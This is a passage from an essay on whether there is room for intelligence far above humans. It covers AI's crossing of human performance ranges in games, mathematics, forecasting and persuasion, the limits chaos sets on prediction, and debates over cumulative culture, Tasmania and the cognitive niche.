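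In his last explanation, Alexander drops the idea that human intelligence spans a narrow band. On a scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every person would be cleverer than a chimpanzee, but most of the scale would lie within the human range. As a very rough check, he compared brain volumes. In a sample of 46 men, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the gap between the largest of them and the smallest brain in the sample is 550, similar to the range among the men.

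The check is weak, as he says, because a mutation can make a brain work worse without making it smaller. The answer also depends on whether we subtract or divide. Encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 compared with 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of three compared with five).

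Alexander drew two opposite lessons for AI from the wide range of human intelligence. Machines improving at a steady rate would take a long time to cross it. But if evolution produced so much extra intelligence in so little time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

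### How long machines took to cross

AI Impacts first estimated that chess programs took roughly 40 years to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and that Go programs covered most of the human range in about 25. Its later estimates are longer, partly because they count from beginner level to beyond the best human. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts 2020) gives about 49 years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) gives more than 30, from some time before 1987 to 2017. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that beat him.

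AI also took decades to cross the human range in other games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years, ending in 1994. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives 21 years for AI to go from beginner to high professional level in that real-time strategy video game.

AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, on a test of sorting photographs into categories. Reaching the untrained level had taken more than 14 years. The first chess programs, by contrast, already played like beginners, and nearly all the effort went into the human range. This fits Alexander's idea about the brain's purpose, because even an untrained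 person sees very well, so a machine has to be good at seeing before it enters the human range.

How fast a machine crosses the human range also depends on its method. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that old chess programs searched every sequence of moves to a certain depth. A chess position has around 35 legal moves, so a program that checks them all needs about 35 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. If computing power doubles every two years, that increase takes about ten years. Programs used shortcuts to do better than this, but their slow improvement was partly due to an inefficient method.

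Since 2022, machines have crossed much of the human range in some difficult intellectual contests. In competitive programming, people write short programs to solve puzzles against the clock, and the website Codeforces gives them ratings similar to Elo's. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave that model a rating of 392, in the bottom 5% of contestants. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for its model o3, above about 99.8% of contestants. But the best humans were rated near 4000, and a gap of almost 1,300 points gives the weaker side an expected score of less than one in a thousand. The gap had closed by September 2025, when an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the best human team solved 11.

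This took about two and a half years. A fairer count might be nearer four years, because DeepMind's AlphaCode reached roughly the middle of the field in early 2022 by generating huge numbers of programs and filtering them. The Codeforces scale also leaves out the bottom of the human range, since everyone on it can already program.

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) gave the same competition problems to people of weak and strong mathematical ability. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. The best language model got 6.9%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a sample of the problems in 2024. So machines went from the student's score to above the medallist's in a little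 over two years.

But a machine can reach the top of a benchmark without crossing the human range. The medallist had only ten points left to gain, so the test could hardly distinguish him from a far better mathematician. A machine may also have seen similar questions in training. The olympiad has the opposite problem. Most people would score close to zero, so a machine has to pass nearly everyone before its score begins to rise. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, though they took up to three days on some problems. A year later Gemini scored 35 within the contest's time limit, which was enough for gold, but some of the teenagers got full marks.

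The lower end of the human range is often hard to find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to measure how long AI takes to cross the range, changed its aim partly because some programs are only tested against experts. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images, the record in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* starts just below expert level, but machines still took about ten years to reach that level.

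The recent crossings show that not every human skill takes decades to cross. They don't prove that the human range is narrow, because fast progress can also make a crossing quick. Suppose that a skill takes 24 doublings of computing power to cross. With one doubling every two years, as in the era of chess programs, this takes 48 years. If developers quadruple the computing power they use every year, it takes 12. Two and a half years is shorter still, so either these skills have a narrower range in the engineering sense or better methods account for much of the speed. Language models probably progressed faster in part because they learn from text written by people at every level of skill, which the early chess programs could not do.

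## How much room is there above the best human performance?

A machine that matches the best humans at a task may still have a lot of room to improve, or almost none. Premise 1 is true only if much room remains at the tasks that matter.

The general reason to expect room above the best human performance is that the brain evolved under limits that have little to do with thinking well. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so for most of human history a bigger brain meant finding more food. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. These limits make each other worse. The speed of a signal in an insulated nerve fibre is roughly proportional to the fibre's thickness, so doubling the speed takes about four times the volume. That makes the brain bigger, which gives its signals further to travel and the body more tissue to feed. Engineers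 building an artificial system can avoid most of these limits.

Human reasoning has also had little time to evolve. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that seeing and moving rest on hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or about 200 generations. Bostrom adds that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they started one as soon as they were able to.

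These arguments make it unlikely that the human brain is the best possible thinking machine. But a far better thinking machine might do only slightly better than people at a particular task, because some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance.

### When a task runs out of room

Grace describes three situations in which there is little room to improve on the best human performance. First, people may already know what the best possible performance looks like and be able to get close to it, as with reliably solving a Rubik's cube. Second, they may already have captured most of the possible value. She supposes, for example, that forks are 95% as good as they can be. Third, improvement may soon become so hard that enormous extra effort brings almost no gain.

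Grace expects much more room for improvement where people use methods that suit the task badly. Calculators were always likely to beat people at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in mind, a limit that arithmetic doesn't require. Grace notices that she seems to use her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics. A mind with machinery made for economics might do much better.

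Noughts and crosses leaves no room for improvement on the best human play. A careful child can learn never to lose, and a superintelligence could at best draw every game against that child.

Checkers (English draughts) is far more complicated, with about 500 billion billion possible positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved it, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their computers worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached those positions. The best human was already close to perfect play. In 1992 Marion Tinsley, the world champion, played Schaeffer's program and won four games, lost two and drew 33. A game can therefore be too complicated for anyone to solve by hand and still leave little room above the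 best human.

Chess had more room above the best human performance. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, in 2014, is the highest any person has reached, while the program Stockfish is rated about 3650 by CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess engines. With that gap, Carlsen would be expected to score about 1.2 points in a hundred games against Stockfish. This figure is approximate because engines now rarely play people, so the two rating scales are only loosely linked. There may not be much room left above Stockfish, since the best engines draw so many games from the normal starting position that organisers of engine tournaments make them start from positions that favour one side.

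DeepMind estimated Go ratings of 3739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and 5185 for AlphaGo Zero a year later. Shin Jin-seo, the leading human player of recent years, has a rating of around 3850 on the website Go Ratings. If the two scales match, he could expect to win about one game in 2,000 against AlphaGo Zero. Pelrine's victories over KataGo show that a program this far ahead in ordinary play can still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

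We can learn little from a machine's first victory over the best human about how much room is left. If machines improve gradually, their lead will be small when they first pass the champion. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and nobody could have inferred from that score that engines would later lead the best humans by more than 700 rating points.

Grace also warns that in contests generally, a much better player can win nearly every game, but there are no more points to win than before. If both sides have access to better players, neither ends up ahead.

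### Open problems in mathematics

A machine that solves an open mathematical problem has done something no mathematician had done. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the unit distance problem as an example. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and made a conjecture about the answer. An OpenAI model settled the conjecture in an 18-page proof.

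Such successes are hard to interpret because AI companies rarely disclose how many problems their systems failed to solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a fairer test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of more than 1,200 problems that Erdős posed. He chose 68 of the 652 unsolved ones based on their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Epoch let five AI models try each problem once, and a try could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 working hours. To succeed, a model had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

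OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. One was the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, which is about sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. Erdős had conjectured a limit on how tightly such numbers can be packed, and Astra disproved the conjecture in two of four attempts.

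Epoch ran all five solutions through a proof checker built by the organisation that develops Lean, so these results have the best independent support. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had human or machine solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Anyone can run the Lean proofs in that release through a checker, but mathematicians still need to read any proof that exists only as an ordinary paper. Checking by computer can also be a huge job. The Lean version of the 18-page unit distance proof is 1.2 million lines long.

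Astra solved only two of the 68 problems, but a good mathematician who spent three days on each would probably have solved none. At least one of its solutions was not a fluke, since Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each. This shows that it was possible to do better than mathematicians had done with the attention they had given the problem. It is weaker evidence about what they could have done, since nobody knows how many of them had seriously tried. Astra made two to five attempts at most of the problems it failed to solve, so its lead over mathematicians is uneven at best.

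### Limits set by chaos

Some systems become unpredictable because small errors grow. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. A meteorologist who halves the error in the initial measurements can then forecast two days further ahead with the same accuracy. For any improvement, the gain is

extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement factor)

Making measurements a thousand times better is equivalent to halving their error about ten times, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so it adds about 20 days. A millionfold improvement adds about 40.

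Even these gains are optimistic, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that each further improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before it, the total would never exceed ten days, however good the instruments became. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

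Recent work with machine learning has reopened the question. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model. This cut its average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But Vonich and Hakim found these adjustments by using the weather that followed, which a forecaster can't know in advance. When they put the same starting conditions into another model, the error fell by at most 21%, so many of the adjustments were probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig also found that a model of this kind fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

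If politics and war are chaotic in the same way, a brilliant strategist would gain little from planning years ahead. Grace imagines a world in which schemes can get only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty overwhelms them. However, controlling something often takes less foresight than predicting it. A driver can't predict every gust of wind on a long journey but can stay on the road by correcting the steering. Nobody has measured how fast errors double in human affairs, so the best evidence is how well people and machines forecast them.

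### Forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that people are already near the limit at forecasting and persuasion. They think AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess, in only a few real-world tasks, because in many others the world is too random for anyone to do much better. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the human forecasters worked in teams with simple automated tools. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, quotes both predictions in full.

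Randomness limits how good forecasting scores can be. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody could know more than this. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% will score 0.22. Chance accounts for 0.21 of each score, so even much better judgement makes only a small difference.

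But 70% is the limit only for someone with a particular set of information. A forecaster who learned more might be able to say 95% for some of these events and 10% for others, and nobody knows how much there is to learn. Some people do forecast much better than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites 2015 research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues on superforecasters, people who have repeatedly come top in forecasting tournaments. It found that they could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

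The most careful recent comparison between people and machines comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Between January and April 2026, it gave the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI systems, which could not see the human answers. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Metaculus combined the ten people's forecasts into a team forecast, and did the same for the AI systems that had performed best on a separate set of questions.

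The AI team scored −1.25 on a scale where zero is a tie, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the humans were slightly ahead, by a margin that chance could easily explain. In the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03. As individuals, nine of the ten best humans still finished above every AI system in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports more favourable results for AI systems, several of which were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. ForecastBench is a continuing test that takes some questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or publish forecasts, and generates the rest by computer from economic, financial and other data. On the platform questions, a system from Cassi AI became the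 first to rank above the median superforecaster.

The human forecasts date from 2024, however, and the institute extrapolates from them for comparison with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally rely on teamwork and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but the institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

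Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August beat the market price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. So these questions can show that a system keeps up with the crowd, but they have not yet shown that people or machines can do better.

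On 5 September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. AI systems also came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports. Two months earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI victory at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. One man in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

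The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, because its entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Rankings also depend heavily on how many questions an entrant answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an AI system that came 33rd among more than 1,100 entrants in the spring, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best humans on political questions, but he now thinks it is close.

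These results are only just consistent with the prediction about forecasting. AI had not clearly beaten a team of trained people when Metaculus last compared them. But Narayanan and Kapoor based the prediction on the view that people are already near the limit of how well anything can forecast, and a tie between people and machines that are still improving quickly is no evidence of that.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* examines Daniel Reeves's evidence for a limit to forecasting skill. Reeves co-authored a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. Scott Alexander replies that these percentages understate the improvement. In sports, a model that knew each team's record beat one that knew only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points, and the market gained another 0.4. Switching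 to the market therefore helped half as much as learning how good the teams were. He adds that leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep sport unpredictable, because nobody would watch if the winner were obvious. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

Knowing what would happen if they took a particular action is more useful to anyone seeking power than knowing what will happen anyway. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But AI did significantly worse about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind superforecasters on these questions.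 A system that wins a forecasting tournament could therefore still be a poor strategist.

### Persuasion

The evidence that AI outperforms the best humans is much stronger in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were matched with partners at random and weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic, to show how much ratings changed without persuasion.

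The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to international debating champions. The best performers could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
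| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the elite debaters. Its lead over the debaters was bigger than their 3.6-point lead over ordinary people. As coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only one point, which may have been chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none of the effects was larger than the AI's average.

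The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length, and it tied with the coached debaters. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction cut the number of factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups, the persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. The researchers think the volume of information explains most of the AI's advantage. This is plausible, but the restriction changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

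Accuracy seems to have mattered little. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were barely more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of the claims were false.

The experiment may also have exaggerated the gap in speed. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled pasting, and people couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A human campaigner can normally paste in prepared answers.

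A fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude by about 21 pence.

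These results are evidence against the claim that people are near the limit of persuasion, at least by text. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing one's mind about a policy isn't against one's interest, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is only very mildly so. A much better test would be persuading people to hand over their savings or to help a stranger break into their employer's computers.

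Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have replied to the 2026 results on forecasting or persuasion. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated their general position in September 2025, and they plan to publish a book on the subject in 2027.

AI's lead in persuasion is large compared with the differences between human persuaders, but there was no lead when AI and humans were matched for speed and length. The lead also shrank with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had vanished for both.

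Real campaigns also have to get people to listen. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, and people who would refuse such a conversation may be harder to persuade. People may also be more easily persuaded by friends, doctors and others they trust than by the strangers in the experiment.

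## Did individual intelligence make humans dominant over other animals?

Chimpanzees are stronger than people for their size, but people decide which forests chimpanzees keep and which chimpanzees live in zoos. The usual explanation, which Russell's gorilla problem relies on, is that people are more intelligent. Grace thinks this is wrong if it means individual intelligence. She thinks people are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over time.

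### Large brains came long before control

Human brains reached their present size range long before humans controlled other species. The oldest fossils that many researchers assign to our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, found that these people's brains were already within the size range of brains today.

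| Years ago (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 300,000 | Brain size is within today's range |
| 100,000 to 35,000 | Brain shape reaches its present form |
| 45,000 | Most of Australia's largest animals have died out |
| 13,000 to 11,000 | Many of the largest animals in the Americas die out |
| 12,000 | Farming begins |
| 5,000 | Writing begins |
| 250 | The Industrial Revolution begins |

People have farmed for only about 4% of the time since the time of the Jebel Irhoud fossils. Before that there were few people, perhaps one to ten million worldwide when farming began. Today people and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals, according to *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo. Chimpanzees lost control of their fate even later. Conservationists commonly estimate that their numbers fell from at least a million in 1900 to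 between 170,000 and 300,000 now. Human brains have not grown since farming began, and if anything have shrunk a little since the last ice age, though researchers dispute when this happened and by how much.

The dates weaken the standard claim less than they seem to. Neubauer and colleagues found that the brain stayed the same size but slowly became rounder, so people 300,000 years ago may have thought less well than people do now. But even if the brain took its present form as late as 35,000 years ago, farming didn't begin until more than 20,000 years later.

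The extinctions also suggest that foragers with stone tools already had considerable power over other animals. Researchers still debate how much hunting and a changing climate each contributed. Overhunting a species to extinction is also very different from the control people now have over cattle, since the hunters neither planned the extinction nor gained from it.

Compounding knowledge would also produce a long delay. Suppose a population's stock of useful knowledge doubles every 10,000 years. After 300,000 years it will have doubled 30 times and grown about a billionfold, but half of it will have been gained in the last 10,000 years. An observer would see almost no change for most of that time, even if the people were as clever at the start as at the end.

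Climate may explain part of the wait too. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in a 2001 paper, *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, that the ice age climate was too dry and too changeable for farming. Farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the ice age's end, which suggests that people had long been capable of it. So the dates show that a large brain is not enough for control over other species, but they don't show whether it was necessary.

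### What one person can work out

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations, until it goes beyond what any individual could invent. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates how much people depend on it with stories of explorers who starved in places where local people lived well.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two Royal Navy ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them near King William Island the following year. In April 1848 the 105 surviving men abandoned the ships and set off south on foot, and all of them died. Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for generations. They built snow houses, wore caribou-skin clothing and hunted seals at breathing holes in the ice. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned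 about clothing and sledges from the Netsilik, then sailed on through the passage.

Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers began to make their own nardoo flour. Untreated nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha's preparation made it safe, but the explorers skipped some of the steps. Burke and Wills ate their fill of it every day, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party found him.

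Franklin's men are an imperfect test of human ingenuity. More than a hundred of them arrived at once in a place that supported small, scattered bands, many were probably ill, and the Netsilik themselves sometimes went hungry. The nardoo case is a better test, although scurvy may have contributed to the deaths. The men who ate it had plenty of the plant and only lacked knowledge of how to prepare it. The method is hard to deduce because badly prepared nardoo does its harm slowly, so even a clever person would have little reason to suspect a missing step.

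Grace makes the same point by comparing two imaginary people: Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly other people's. He also has far better ways of working with others, such as banks and instant messages, while Alice might manage an occasional meeting of several tribes.

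This is a good argument that differences in power between people at different times have little to do with differences in their brains. But it does not explain why people have more power than chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee living on Bob's street still could not order the drinks.

### How a population keeps a skill

If power comes from accumulated knowledge, it matters how a population accumulates knowledge and how it can lose it. Henrich proposed a mathematical model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person they know of, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most do worse than the expert, typically by an amount α. But results vary, to a degree measured by β, and a few learners do better than the expert through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them. The average level of skill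 changes in each generation by

change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is the loss from poor copying. The second is the gain from copying the best, and it grows with N because the best of a thousand attempts is likely to be better than the best of ten.

A difficult skill with α = 8 and β = 1, in arbitrary units, improves by about 0.87 per generation with 4,000 learners but declines by about 0.52 with 1,000. It breaks even at around 1,700 learners. An easier skill, with α = 5, still improves with 1,000 learners and needs only about 83 to avoid decline. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills first, while its simple ones may go on improving. These numbers are illustrative, and Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate α and β for real tools.

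He applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and he estimates that perhaps 800 of them would have been learning any one craft. The Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction about simple skills.

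Henrich argues that the Tasmanians could have used the missing tools. He compares them with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder climate and also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they kept in touch with groups further north.

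### The dispute over Tasmania

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they did. He thinks people more likely dropped skills because they had changed how they got food or adopted different technology.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, go further and doubt that Tasmanian culture became simpler at all. Bone points are the only thing the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces, all of which are harder to make. They may never have fished much, because some of the fish bones at Rocky Cape could have come from seals' stomachs.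 Henrich had acknowledged that possibility and said his argument didn't depend on fishing.

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. In small societies children seem to learn mostly from their parents, and in a model where they learn only from their parents, population size makes no difference. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only a fifth of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change at a fifth of the speed, but the break-even population stays the same. The model fails only if people learn from nobody but their parents, and there is good evidence from hunters and fishers that people learn from others too.

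The comparisons between societies are harder to settle. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes. In two, larger populations had more complex tools, and in the other six they did not. One of the critics, Mark Collard, had himself led a study that found a link, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013). Among 40 farming and herding groups, those with more people had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Henrich and colleagues answer that the negative studies counted only the members of each group, while the model concerns everyone who shares information, and neighbouring foragers often share a great deal. This is a fair point, but it makes the model hard to test, since nobody can easily find out who learned from whom thousands of years ago.

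Experiments have given mixed results too. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people build virtual tools in a computer game, and larger groups were better at preserving and improving them. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had successive groups make paper planes, and the planes improved most in the smaller populations. Paper planes may be too simple to need a large population, and seeing more designs may have made learning harder.

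The critics seem to be right about Tasmania, because a decline in one easily made tool is little evidence of a general loss of skill. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and wrote that little depended on it. The broader claim that people get most of their abilities from others doesn't depend on it either. In *Complexity and technological evolution*, Vaesen and Houkes (2017) even question whether technologies generally become more complex over generations, because the data sets are few and unrepresentative. But a technology can improve without becoming more complex, and Burke and Wills would have needed the Yandruwandha recipe whether or not there is a general trend toward complexity.

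### The cognitive niche

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual minds a much larger role. His explanation, which builds on the work of John Tooby and Irven DeVore, starts from the fact that nearly all food is part of some other organism, and organisms evolve defences against being eaten. Animals evolve speed and armour, and plants evolve poisons. Their predators evolve better weapons in response, and this arms race moves at the pace of natural selection.

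Humans escaped that pace because they reason about cause and effect. They can invent a trap in an afternoon, test it and change it the next day, while the prey needs many generations to evolve a defence. Pinker quotes an account of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who smoked an armadillo in its burrow and couldn't find where to dig. One hunter knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the hole and twirled it so the others could hear the knot through the ground. They dug there and found the animal at once. They had learned some of the technique from others and improvised the rest.

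Pinker thinks that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Language makes cooperation more worthwhile because it lets people do each other large favours while giving up little. Someone who teaches fishing still knows how to fish, whereas someone who gives away a fish no longer has it. Cooperation in turn gives people a reason to share what they know, and having more to share makes reasoning more useful.

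Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind. Whiten and Erdal, in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, call the standard version of the theory "compelling, yet insufficient". They add egalitarianism, mind-reading (working out what others think and want) and culture to explain how a medium-sized ape managed to hunt large animals in competition with specialised carnivores. The disagreement is largely about emphasis, since Pinker's account already includes cooperation and learning from others.

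The genetic evidence for Pinker's account is still thin. The account predicts that natural selection favoured many genes for intelligence, language and sociality in the human line, and his first example was FOXP2, a gene that affects speech. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues published *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*. This weakens the example, although selection could still have acted on the gene earlier.

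Apes that grew up among people provide stronger evidence that individual minds matter. Kanzi, a bonobo at a research centre in Georgia, learned to communicate with printed symbols and to strike sharp flakes from stones. In a test of 660 spoken requests, such as to put one object in another, he responded correctly to 72%, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl (Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, 1993). This was remarkable for a bonobo, but the girl went on to learn far more, while Kanzi could use only a little of the human culture around him. The tests that compared apes with young children likewise found the children's biggest lead in social learning.

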